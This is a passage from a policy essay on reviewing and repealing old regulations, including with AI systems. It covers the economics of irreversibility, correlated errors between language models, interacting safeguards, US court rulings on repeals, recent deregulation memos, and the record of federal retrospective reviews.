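The threshold applies to a choice between deleting a rule now and never deleting it, but a reviewer can often wait and learn more. Two papers showed why this matters when a step cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land whose value people might later understand better. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The averages leave out the chance to learn more and change course, which planners lose once they build the road.

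The same reasoning applies to a rule. Suppose that deleting an obsolete rule gains $1 million, of which $100,000 comes in the first year, that deleting a live one loses $10 million, and that p is 7%. This is below the threshold of 9%, so deleting the rule today looks worthwhile, with an average gain of $230,000. But if an engineering study will establish within a year whether the rule is live, waiting for it costs an average of $93,000 in lost savings and avoids an average loss of $700,000 (a 7% chance of losing $10 million). Waiting therefore raises the average gain to about $840,000.

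Obsolete rules go on doing harm while a reviewer waits. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the study will take more than about seven years. If nobody is doing a study, waiting costs $93,000 a year and gains nothing. Chesterton set no time limit when he told the reviewer to "go away and think", but by Bernanke's reasoning the reviewer should do so only for as long as the thinking is likely to turn something up.

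The case for waiting is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, which most deletions are. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. A more practical exception is that keeping a rule may also do permanent damage. If an obsolete requirement holds up a medicine, some patients will die before the reviewer finishes searching for the requirement's purpose.

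### Two hundred mistakes

Suppose an AI system flags 100,000 rules for deletion, 2% of them are live, and a further screening catches 90% of the live ones. The screening saves 1,800 live rules, and the agency wrongly deletes the other 200.

That may still be worthwhile. If the screening never mistakes an obsolete rule for a live one, the agency deletes 98,200 rules, of which only 0.2% are live, below the 0.5% threshold. With a gain of $1 million for each obsolete rule and a loss of $200 million for each live one, the deletions gain $98 billion and lose $40 billion. Deleting more rules at the same odds does not make the decision a bad one. But an official who deletes them all should expect about 200 mistakes and plan for them, even though someone who deleted just one would probably never see any harm from it.

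The result depends heavily on the share of flagged rules that are live, which nobody knows in advance. If 10% are live instead of 2%, the same screening lets through 1,000 wrongful deletions, and the exercise gains $90 billion but loses $200 billion. One way to tell which share is closer to the truth is to investigate a random sample before deleting anything. Among 1,000 rules that passed the screening, investigators should find about two live ones if the share is 2% and eleven if it is 10%, provided they can recognise a live purpose that the screening missed.

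Scale also makes better searching worth paying for. In the first case, a second screening that caught half of the remaining 200 live rules would save $20 billion, or about $200,000 for every rule on the list. But if each obsolete rule costs $100,000 a year, keeping all 98,000 of them during the screening would cost nearly $10 billion a year, so the screening would have to finish within about two years to save more than the delay costs.

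### One model and its blind spot

The total of 200 doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. A single model may overlook the same kind of evidence every time, such as reasons that appear only in scanned accident reports, and its mistakes could then all be in aviation or mining.

Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the decision-makers who share it fail together.

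Adding a second model is the obvious remedy. If it also misses 10% of live rules, and its misses are unrelated to the first model's, only 20 of the 2,000 live rules will get past both. If it misses half of the rules the first model missed, 100 will get past both.

There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of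 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

Newer models have replaced most of these, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect more varied mistakes from better models. The researchers also had models grade one another. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. An AI system that checks another's deletions could likewise approve a mistaken deletion because it would have made the same one.

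*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that the amount of excess agreement between models depends on the baseline used to measure it. Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. This matters for explaining why the models fail together, but less for an agency deciding whether to rely on a second model, because both are likely to miss a rule's purpose if it is hard to find, whether or not they learned from the same data.

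### Safeguards that each look redundant

A review can also go wrong when every individual judgement is correct. Suppose a fire starts in a certain type of building once every ten years on average, and causes $200 million of damage if nothing stops it. One rule requires a sprinkler and another requires a fireproof door. Each safeguard costs $500,000 a year and fails in one fire in a hundred, and their failures are independent.

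| Safeguards required | Chance that nothing stops a fire | Average fire damage per year | Cost of safeguards per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Either one | 1 in 100 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Neither | Certain | $20,000,000 | $0 | $20,000,000 |

A reviewer who considers the sprinkler rule alone correctly finds that deleting it saves $500,000 a year and adds only $198,000 in damage. The same is true of the door rule. But an agency that deletes both rules ends up about $19 million a year worse off.

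One of the two rules in this example is surplus, and keeping both would be a small wrongful retention. The mistake is to test each rule on the assumption that the other will stay. A reviewer who deleted the sprinkler rule and then reassessed the door rule would find that removing it too added nearly $20 million in damage. In a slow, sequential review, this reassessment happens naturally if the second reviewer knows about the first deletion. It does not happen when an AI system assesses every rule against today's code and an agency deletes the whole list at once.

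Real safeguards are rarely fully independent. If one power failure would disable both safeguards, the second adds less protection than the table suggests. Even so, the FAA had this kind of reason to keep fire-resistant waste bins after it added smoke detectors to aircraft lavatories.

Testing every combination is impossible. A list of 100,000 rules contains about five billion pairs, and testing pairs would not be enough because some hazards have three or four safeguards. A more manageable method is to sort the rules by the harm they might prevent and assess each group together. But this requires guessing every rule's purpose, and a rule with a hidden purpose is the most likely to be put in the wrong group.

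### Too many suspects

If fires increase after an agency deletes one fire rule, investigators know which deletion to examine first. If the agency deleted a thousand rules on the same day, they have to consider all of them, along with everything else that changed that year.

They could narrow these down by restoring half of the rules, checking whether the fires subside, and then dividing the remaining candidates again. Finding one harmful deletion among 1,024 would take ten rounds. If the fires are so rare that each round takes two years, the search will last twenty years. It will fail if dozens of deletions each contributed a little.

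The case for reversible trials is weaker when tracing harm to a particular deleted rule is slow, because an agency can't restore a rule in time unless it knows which one to restore. If the cap on losses rises from $5 million to $50 million as a result, the threshold falls from 17% to about 2%, and the rule with a 7% chance of still serving a purpose no longer qualifies for deletion. An agency can reduce the problem by deleting rules in small batches, at different times or in different regions, and comparing the results, but it then loses some of the speed that made mass deletion attractive.

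The economist Michael Mandel describes a similar problem with the growth of regulation, which he compares to throwing pebbles into a stream. One pebble does nothing, but a hundred will dam the stream. Mandel asks, "Which pebble did the damage?" (quoted in Alex Tabarrok, *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism*, Marginal Revolution, 2018).

### When rules do harm together

Mandel argued that every regulation might pass a cost-benefit test even though the regulations together do harm. If so, testing rules one at a time understates the gain from removing them. Suppose a builder needs two pointless approvals from different offices, each takes a year, and the builder applies for both at once. Abolishing one saves no time, because the builder still has to wait for the other, but abolishing both saves a year. In a rule-by-rule test, neither approval would appear to cause any delay,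 so both would stay.

The objection is sound in principle, and several researchers have tried to measure how much it matters. The best-known estimate is by economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, who released it as a working paper in 2016 and published it in 2020. They combined a model of economic growth with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. In their model, regulation changes how much firms invest in becoming more productive, and the effects compound over time. They estimated these effects using data from 22 industries between 1977 and 2012, then simulated an economy in which regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. By 2012, the simulated economy was about $4 trillion larger than the real one.

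The estimate is still influential. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites it as evidence that deregulation raises productivity. Its critics make three main objections, which Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings 'Trickle Down' Illogic to Regulatory 'Costs' Estimates* sets out:

- The study leaves out most of what regulations are for. Cleaner air and fewer injuries are benefits even when they do not raise GDP.
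- A count of restrictive words is a poor measure of burden.
- Firms might not have put the money they spent on compliance into productive investment. They might have used it for mergers or executive pay.

The Center, which favours stronger regulation, offers the 1978 federal rule on cotton dust as a counterexample. Cases of brown lung disease among American textile workers fell from about 50,000 in the early 1970s to about 700 in the mid-1980s. To comply, mills bought new equipment, and the industry's annual productivity growth rose from about 2.5% to 3.5%. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the rule caused the faster growth, but it shows that productivity can rise under a costly rule.

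Opponents of regulation have also objected to counting words. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?* points out that RegData gives the same weight to a rule about hanging up a poster, which might cost a business a dollar a year, as to a rule requiring scrubbers at power plants, which might cost billions. The Institute was criticising a study that had used RegData and found no harm from regulation.

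In that study, *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) tested the pebble theory directly. If accumulated rules were holding back new businesses, start-ups and movement between jobs should have declined more steeply in heavily regulated industries. They found no significant relationship. The decline was just as widespread in lightly regulated industries, and the result held when they allowed for delayed effects and for regulation of an industry's suppliers. They note that regulation could still make an industry smaller without slowing its turnover of firms and workers.

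Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse disputed the conclusion in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* (2020). They compared it with an earlier study in which a 10% increase in regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms and 0.9% less hiring. They attributed the disagreement to a difference in the outcomes measured. The earlier study used proportional changes in the number of new businesses, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok used new businesses as a share of existing ones. When Chambers and colleagues re-ran the analysis of new businesses on five versions of the data, the effect was negative in four but statistically significant in only two. They did find a link between regulation and declining dynamism when they let the effect vary between industries and over time.

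More recently, *State regulation, jobs, and wages* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that a 25% cut in an American state's restrictions was associated with 4.4% higher employment growth. This difference in the growth rate amounts to roughly 10,000 extra jobs in an average state between 2016 and 2024. All of these studies rely on RegData, so they share its weaknesses.

A better test would count the harm that the rules prevent as well as the harm they do. *The Impact of Commercial Real Estate Regulations on U.S. Output* (Babalievsky, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) partly does this by including congestion, one reason for restricting commercial buildings, in the same model as the restrictions. Most estimates of accumulated cost leave out the harm prevented, so they cannot show how much a government would gain on balance by removing the rules.

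Accumulation could still be a serious problem. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that British departments keep adding requirements because the costs fall outside their own budgets, and that nobody controls the total. But a large total does not show which rules are responsible for it. If counting interactions tripled the gain from deleting the $1 million rule, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 1.5%, still far below 7%. The gain would have to be fifteen times larger to justify deleting a rule whose loss might cost $200 million.

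Evidence about how rules interact is more useful to a reviewer than an estimate of their total cost. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) studied the effects of several federal agencies regulating the same subject. They sorted the Federal Register into 100 topics and used companies' annual reports to work out which topics affected each company. Companies whose topics were divided among more agencies had higher costs, lower productivity and slower growth, even after controlling for the amount of regulation. These effects were much weaker when agencies issued documents jointly. The researchers infer that inconsistent requirements do more damage than duplicate ones. Removing an inconsistency may only require two agencies to agree on a single wording, with no loss of protection. Duplicates are easier for software to find, but they appear to do less damage, and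 some serve as backups.

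## What courts require of an agency that repeals a rule

When nobody knows what a federal regulation is for, courts in the United States require the agency that wants to repeal it to make the case, rather than the people who want to keep it. Congress can repeal a statute without giving a reason, and a company can drop one of its own procedures the same way. Judges have spent centuries working out what old statutes were for because they have to apply them, and one of their methods would also suit a reviewer of old rules.

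### The harm that a law answered

In Heydon's Case (1584), an English court had to interpret a statute connected with the monasteries, which Henry VIII had dissolved more than four decades earlier. The lawyer Edward Coke reported that judges should ask four questions about any statute:

1. What was the law before it?
2. What was the "mischief and defect" that the earlier law failed to deal with?
3. What remedy did Parliament choose?
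4. What was the true reason for the remedy?

*The Mischief Rule* (Bray, 2021) distinguishes a law's mischief, the problem that led the legislature to enact it, from its purpose, which is what the legislature wanted it to achieve. Because the mischief is a problem in the world, there can be evidence of it even if the legislators never explained themselves. Bray lists public debate, government reports and common knowledge among the places to look. English courts used official reports to identify the mischief even when they refused to read the debates in Parliament.

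The four questions work well for the rule requiring ashtrays by aircraft lavatories. The earlier rule covered only compartments where smoking was allowed. The mischief was a lavatory fire, the remedy was an ashtray by the door, and the reason for the remedy was to keep cigarettes out of the waste bin.

Bray also discusses a hypothetical law of medieval Bologna that forbade shedding blood in the municipal palace. If the mischief was a spate of violence, the law does not cover a barber who nicks a customer, but it does if people believed that any spilled blood made the city unclean. A reviewer deciding whether to delete the law would have to check either whether the palace was still violent or whether people still held that belief, and the text doesn't indicate which. In the sixteenth century, the lawyer William Fleetwood complained about interpreters who got the mischief wrong because they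 inferred it from the statute's text. An AI system that has only the legal code would also have to infer the mischief that way.

The mischief rule has limits. Some laws, such as the British acts that encouraged people to find a way to measure longitude, did not respond to any mischief, and identifying the original mischief will not reveal a function that a rule acquired later. American judges also disagree about using it. Georgia's code requires courts to keep in view "the old law, the evil, and the remedy", but Justice Antonin Scalia, a leading advocate of deciding cases on the text alone, rejected the mischief rule.

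### The car-restraint rule

The mischief rule helps judges interpret a law, but it does not require anyone to look for the mischief behind a law before repealing it. Federal agencies, however, have a duty to explain their decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments on it, a procedure called notice and comment. A court can set aside the result if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on how this standard applies to repeals is about airbags.

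In 1967, the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. It then turned to passive restraints, which protect passengers without any action on their part. These were either airbags or automatic belts, the latter attached to the door and closing around the passenger. Over about 60 notices, the department imposed, amended, rescinded and reimposed a requirement for passive restraints. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose either device and was due to take effect for large cars first, in the 1982 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year.

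In 1981, a new transportation secretary reopened the matter because the car industry was struggling, and NHTSA rescinded the requirement before it took effect. The agency still believed the technology worked. But it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, and manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a five-point rise in belt use, and it thought $1 billion was too much to spend on such an uncertain benefit. It also feared that an ineffective rule would turn the public against safety regulation.

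The insurer State Farm challenged the repeal. The manufacturers replied that a court should judge the repeal of a rule as leniently as a decision not to make one. Justice White (1983) rejected this argument for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* An agency that makes a rule has judged that the rule will carry out the statute, so repealing it reverses that judgment, and the agency must supply a reasoned analysis. If there was any presumption, White wrote, it was "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record".

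All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed this test. If people were going to detach their belts, the agency could have stopped accepting detachable belts and required airbags, which it still considered effective. Its explanation did not discuss that option. The manufacturers' lawyers offered reasons against airbags in court, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the Court refused to consider reasons the agency itself had not given.

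The justices split five to four on whether NHTSA had also dismissed detachable belts too quickly. The majority pointed out that people must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts sometimes, so inertia might turn many of them into regular users. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation on this point was adequate.

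The Court also said that an agency may repeal a rule because of serious uncertainty about whether it works, but the agency has to explain the evidence it has and, in general, why it is acting before looking for more. This resembles the economic argument for waiting when a study could settle the matter, although the Court did not ask for any calculation.

The court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering it to keep the rule. The Transportation Department eventually adopted a new standard that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to a later Justice Department brief.

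### Changing course

After *State Farm*, some appeals courts required more explanation from an agency that changed its policy. The appeals court in New York required the agency to explain why its original reasons were no longer decisive and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one. This requirement was close to the principle of Chesterton's fence, but the Supreme Court rejected it as a general requirement in a case about swearing on television.

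The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated expletives in broadcasts, but in 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent. In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, which upheld the change, Justice Scalia (2009) wrote that an agency need not convince a court that its new policy is better than the old one. The new policy must be lawful, and the agency must have good reasons for it, believe it to be better, and show that it knows it is changing policy. The agency must explain more fully if its new factual findings contradict its earlier ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. FindLaw's commentary counts Justice Kennedy with the four dissenters on how much an agency must explain, although he joined that part of Scalia's opinion.

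Scalia also distinguished evidence that an agency could easily obtain from evidence that nobody could obtain. The Commission did not have to prove that swearing harms children, because no one could run the experiment. The same reasoning could help an agency that keeps a rule against a rare disaster but cannot show that the rule has prevented one, and it could equally help an agency that repeals such a rule but cannot prove that the repeal is safe.

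In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the department had acted arbitrarily in ending DACA. Since 2012, this programme had let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay for two years at a time and apply for permission to work. The department ended it in 2017 after the attorney general advised that it was illegal. His legal objection concerned the recipients' eligibility for benefits, but the department had not considered ending only that eligibility and continuing to defer their deportation. It had also not considered how far people had relied on the programme. A new secretary gave further reasons nine months later, but the Court disregarded most of them because they came after the decision to end the programme.

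The department had to assess the strength of the interests of people who had relied on DACA and weigh them against its other concerns, but it did not have to protect everyone who had relied on the program. This requirement may be the law's best protection for an old rule's unplanned second function, because people who depend on a rule can cite their reliance whatever its makers intended.

### What an agency can still miss

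None of these decisions requires a repeal to be wise. A court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's. NHTSA could lawfully have abandoned the restraint rule if it had given a rational explanation for rejecting the alternatives, even though the explanation would not have changed the number of people killed in crashes.

The omission in *State Farm* was also unusually easy to spot, because the agency's own files contained estimates of the lives at stake. When a rule's purpose is hidden, the files contain no such evidence. If the FAA had lost its 1974 directive and every document about the fire that led to it, it might propose to repeal the lavatory ashtray requirement as a relic. It could explain that airlines ban smoking, that lavatories have smoke detectors and that a missing ashtray can delay a flight. A court comparing this explanation with the record would find no omission.

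The law relies largely on public comment to protect useful rules whose purpose is no longer visible. A flight attendant who still catches smokers could write to the agency to explain why planes need ashtrays, and the agency would have to respond if the point was significant. But this works only if someone who knows what the rule does hears about the proposal in time. Passengers are unlikely to write in about ashtrays, and when a proposal deletes a thousand rules at once, people who might object have more to read.

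The same procedure delays the removal of obsolete rules. The work of changing a regulation may help explain why the FAA spent almost 30 years granting exemptions from its rule about the "No Smoking" switch. An agency with thousands of obsolete rules has reason to want a faster way to remove them.

### Repeal without public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts have generally read this good-cause exception narrowly.

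In April 2025 President Trump's memorandum *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025) told agencies to repeal any regulation that was unlawful on its face, and to do so without public comment if the good cause exception allowed. It listed ten Supreme Court decisions against which agencies should check their rules, including *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

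The memorandum also required an agency that repealed a rule in this way to attach a brief statement of why the exception applied. If the agency identified a rule as potentially unlawful but decided not to repeal it, it had to send the White House a one-page explanation. Officials therefore had to justify keeping a rule they had identified, whereas in *State Farm* a rule stayed in place unless the agency could justify removing it.

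In October the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House, issued its own memo. OIRA complained that agencies "do not appear to be fully maximizing their energy" in using the exception, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*. It encouraged interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment. It also promised to review repeals of facially unlawful rules within 14 days and other deregulation within 28. The previous maximum was 120 days, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

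The administration argues that enforcing an unlawful rule harms the public, and that comments are pointless if the law requires repeal anyway. This is persuasive when a court has already struck down the same provision, because no comment could save it and a long procedure would only prolong the burden on people who still obey it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* (2025) welcomes *Loper Bright* as an opportunity to undo decades of agency overreach, though it also advises agencies to be methodical.

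The argument is weaker for rules that no court has considered. The October memo told agencies to use the exception if they were convinced that a rule was unlawful and their position had "a reasonably good chance of success on the merits". If that meant a 60% chance, for example, an agency that repealed 100 such rules would expect to remove 40 lawful ones. *Loper Bright* also gave courts, not agencies, the final word on what a statute means. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the government now appears to win significantly fewer disputes over the meaning of statutes. This suggests that more old rules are vulnerable, but also that an agency's confidence in its own legal reading is less reliable than it used to be.

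Several critics object to the loss of procedure. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm, calls the October memo's reading of the exception "aggressive and novel". Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) warns that broad use of the "facially unlawful" label could make repeals easier to challenge in court. Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, fears that faster review will lead to less rigorous analysis and less coordination between agencies. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues that the April memorandum puts environmental, consumer and worker protections at risk.

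*Regents* is also a problem for the policy. The attorney general's view that DACA was illegal bound the homeland security department, but the department still had to consider the people who had relied on DACA and whether to keep the part that the legal objection did not reach. An agency that repeals a whole regulation because one provision exceeds its powers could also fail to consider these things.

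A safeguard may prevent fires even if the agency had no authority to require it. The agency may still have to repeal the unlawful rule, but if it knew about the fires first, it could ask Congress for the authority or find a lawful replacement. Skipping public comment removes its main opportunity to find out. Other sources of warning are shrinking too. Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* notes that agencies no longer need to consult state, local and tribal governments about deregulation with local consequences. The OIRA memo treats OIRA's review and the usual comment procedure as presumptively enough, but it also recommends skipping public comment when an agency considers a rule unlawful.

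### Justifications written by AI

An agency that wants to repeal thousands of rules needs an explanation for each. A language model can draft these explanations, and some agencies, including the US housing department, have already used AI to choose which rules to repeal. In deciding whether to accept such a draft as the agency's own reasoning, a court would probably care less about who wrote it than about who adopted it. Junior staff have long drafted explanations for their superiors to sign. *State Farm* and *Regents* require an agency to give its reasons when it acts, and an official with the authority to repeal a rule could meet that requirement by adopting a model's text at the time of the repeal.

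*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, reaches a similar conclusion about using machine learning to make rules. In one hypothetical case, a model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of three features are likely to harm children. The Food and Drug Administration cannot explain why, and its historical data do not confirm the finding, but it requires extra testing of such drugs because the model has done well in earlier tests. The note argues that an agency could probably satisfy a court by describing how it designed, trained and tested its model. It adds that this would sometimes comply with the law without making the decision transparent or rational, and it favours more public scrutiny of models after a rule is final.

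Language models make it easy for an agency to give reasons that no official has considered. NHTSA lost because it had written nothing about requiring airbags alone, so the Court could infer that the agency had not considered it. A model asked to draft the same notice today would very likely include a competent paragraph rejecting that option, whether or not any official had thought about it. Courts have been able to treat a written reason as some evidence of thought because writing one used to require thought. If one system flagged the rule because no statute required it and another wrote the justification afterwards, the stated reason may also have played no part in the decision. *Regents* would not bar that justification, because it bars only reasons that an agency produces after it acts, and the model would have written this one before the repeal was published.

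The Harvard note's proposal could be adapted to deal with this by having an agency publish, along with its reasons for a repeal, which archives its system searched and how well the system did when tested on rules with known purposes. A judge could not learn either from the wording of the justification.

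## What reviews of existing regulations have found

Every US administration from Jimmy Carter's to Barack Obama's told federal agencies to re-examine existing regulations and decide whether to keep, change or repeal them. *Learning from Experience* (Aldy, 2014) evaluates these retrospective reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The agency that made a rule normally reviews it, and usually looks at one rule at a time. The records are therefore evidence of what people find when they can spend hours or weeks on a rule instead of minutes.

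Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which Congress passed in 1980, requires agencies to review some rules within ten years of issuing them. It covers rules with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. The agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has received, how complex the rule is, whether it overlaps with others, and how much technology and economic conditions have changed.

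Presidents also ran their own campaigns. In 1995 the Clinton administration's National Performance Review led agencies to propose eliminating 16,000 pages of regulations. The George W. Bush administration asked the public to nominate rules for reform and received 71 suggestions in 2001 and more than 300 in 2002. Agencies began revising about 100 rules.

### How many rules changed

The fullest counts come from two audits titled *Reexamining Regulations* (2007 and 2014) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Connor Raso's *Assessing regulatory retrospective review under the Obama administration* (Brookings, 2017) continues the count to the end of the Obama programme.

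| Reviews | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agencies, 2001–2006 | More than 1,300 completed | Compulsory reviews mostly changed nothing; voluntary ones more often led to action |
| 22 agencies, January 2011 to August 2013 | 246 completed, of 665 planned | 225 amended regulations, 18 led to other action, 3 led to none |
| The same 22 agencies, plans of July 2016 | 459 listed | 238 final rules by April 2017 |

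The White House budget office estimated that agencies completed about 800 reviews under Obama. Brookings calculates that even if each review had produced a new rule, those rules would have made up only 3.6% of all rules issued in those years. However, about 14% of the rules that came out of the reviews counted as major, compared with 2% of all rules. A major rule usually has an economic effect of more than $100 million a year.

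Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Aldy examined the first few rules that each of eight agencies had listed for review, 37 in all. The agencies had finished 25 of them by September 2014. Only 14 of the published rules mentioned the review programme, which suggests that some of the work was already under way.

Most compulsory reviews in the first audit led to no changes, while more than nine in ten completed reviews in the second led to an amended regulation. The difference is probably due to how the rules were selected for review. Under Obama, agencies chose the rules themselves and could pick ones they already wanted to change, whereas Section 610 sets a timetable. The Agriculture Department's marketing service completed 11 Section 610 reviews without changing a rule, and in nine cases it explained that it had already amended the rule "numerous times". Neither audit therefore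 shows what share of old rules is obsolete. Estimating that share would require reviewing a random sample.

Agencies usually changed rules without deleting them. They expected 112 of the 246 reviews to make a regulation more effective, 99 to reduce its burden and 93 to clarify it or change its administration, with some reviews counted more than once. The Federal Communications Commission, which ran its own reviews, removed about 190 obsolete regulations. Other reviews added burdens. American Action Forum's *Administration’s Last “Regulatory Review” Adds $22 Billion in Costs* (2016) attributes $22 billion in costs and 17.1 million extra hours of paperwork to the programme. Obama had ordered agencies to expand rules as well as repeal them, so higher costs alone do not show that the reviews failed.

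A careful review can also find that a rule is too weak. Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions in 1990 to protect lakes, streams and forests from acid rain. Later research showed that the cap also reduced fine particles that damage people's health. By the estimates Aldy cites, the ecological benefits may be smaller than the cost of compliance, but the health benefits are about 100 times that cost. A reviewer who recovered the original purpose and counted only the ecological benefits could have concluded that the cap was not worth keeping.

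### What reviewers choose to examine

Agencies often start with the rules that people complain about. At almost all the agencies GAO studied in 2007, petitions were a major reason for voluntary reviews. Morgenstern says in *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* that agencies' reviews typically deal with paperwork and "squeaky-wheel" concerns. Complaints are a good way to find burdens, but a firm knows more about what a rule costs it than about what the rule does for other people.

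Silence about a rule is also an unreliable sign that it needs no changes. Aldy points out that firms that have already paid to comply with a rule may keep quiet about it because it now shuts out competitors. In one mandatory review that GAO examined, the agency received no public comments, did not assess the other factors listed in Section 610, and concluded that the rule needed no changes.

That rule survived because nobody argued for or against it, and the default in such cases was to keep the rule. If the default had been deletion, the rule would have been removed.

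Tight timetables also affect which rules agencies choose to review. Under Obama's order, agencies had a few months to write their plans and then had to report progress every six months. Aldy thinks this encouraged them to list quick fixes and nearly finished projects instead of complicated rules with larger effects.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a good case for one repeal from this period because it knew what harm the rule addressed and what else would prevent it. The rule required petrol pumps to capture the vapour that escapes during refuelling, which contributes to ozone pollution. By 2012 newer cars had equipment that did the same job, so the EPA dropped the requirement and expected this to save $87 million a year. The proposal drew only 30 comments, so the public did little to check this reasoning.

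### How rarely anyone measures a rule's effects

An agency can review a rule without finding out what the rule does. Among the reviews completed between 2001 and 2006, GAO identified only two that focused on checking the original estimates of costs and benefits. In the Obama programme, agencies quantified the savings from 38 of the 246 completed reviews. These figures were mostly forecasts of what a change would save, and GAO did not assess whether the savings occurred.

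Measuring a rule's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Bennear and Olmstead made such an estimate in a study of drinking water, which Aldy describes. After 1996, US water suppliers above a certain size had to send every customer a summary of their violations, while smaller ones only had to post it in a public place. The researchers used this size threshold to compare suppliers, and found that violations fell among those that had to send the summary, a requirement that a reviewer looking for unnecessary paperwork might have cut first.

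The study was possible because the law happened to treat similar suppliers differently. Many rules don't allow such a comparison, and the data may be missing too. When EPA economists tried to work out what five past regulations had actually cost, public data were insufficient for four of them, and the economists turned to industry experts.

Agencies could make later measurement easier by planning for it when they write a rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* recommends that they decide in advance what information to collect. Aldy checked 134 major rules from the budget office's 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress and found that none included a plan for a later review.

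The main exception is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that lost the *State Farm* case. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy*, the agency had completed 92 evaluations of its programme since 1973, which it can do partly because it routinely collects road safety data. A later study of the airbag rules, which Aldy cites, found that the original forecasts had overestimated how well airbags work and underestimated how many people would wear seatbelts.

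Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether agencies' forecasts tend to err in one direction. The White House budget office compared forecasts with outcomes for 47 regulations and concluded that agencies tended to overstate benefits relative to costs. The economist Winston Harrington revised and enlarged the sample and found that agencies more often understated benefits relative to costs. The law professor Cary Coglianese, who discussed such reviews in *Moving Forward with Regulatory Lookback* (2013), has called for common guidelines to stop agencies from substituting "anecdotal, expert-based assessments" for rigorous study of what a rule caused.

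The lack of measurement makes it hard to compare careful review with mass deletion. The records show how many reviews agencies completed and which rules they chose, but not how many rules that still served a purpose would have been struck by a faster review. One test would be to give an AI system the same rules as they stood before each review and count how often it recommended repeal where officials had decided to keep or amend. The officials' decisions would be an imperfect standard, because officials had seldom measured the rules' effects.

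### The SUNSET rule

The records also contain little information about what reviews cost. Agencies told GAO that finding staff time was their biggest obstacle, but only a few had tracked their costs. More detailed estimates come from a dispute over a rule that never took effect.

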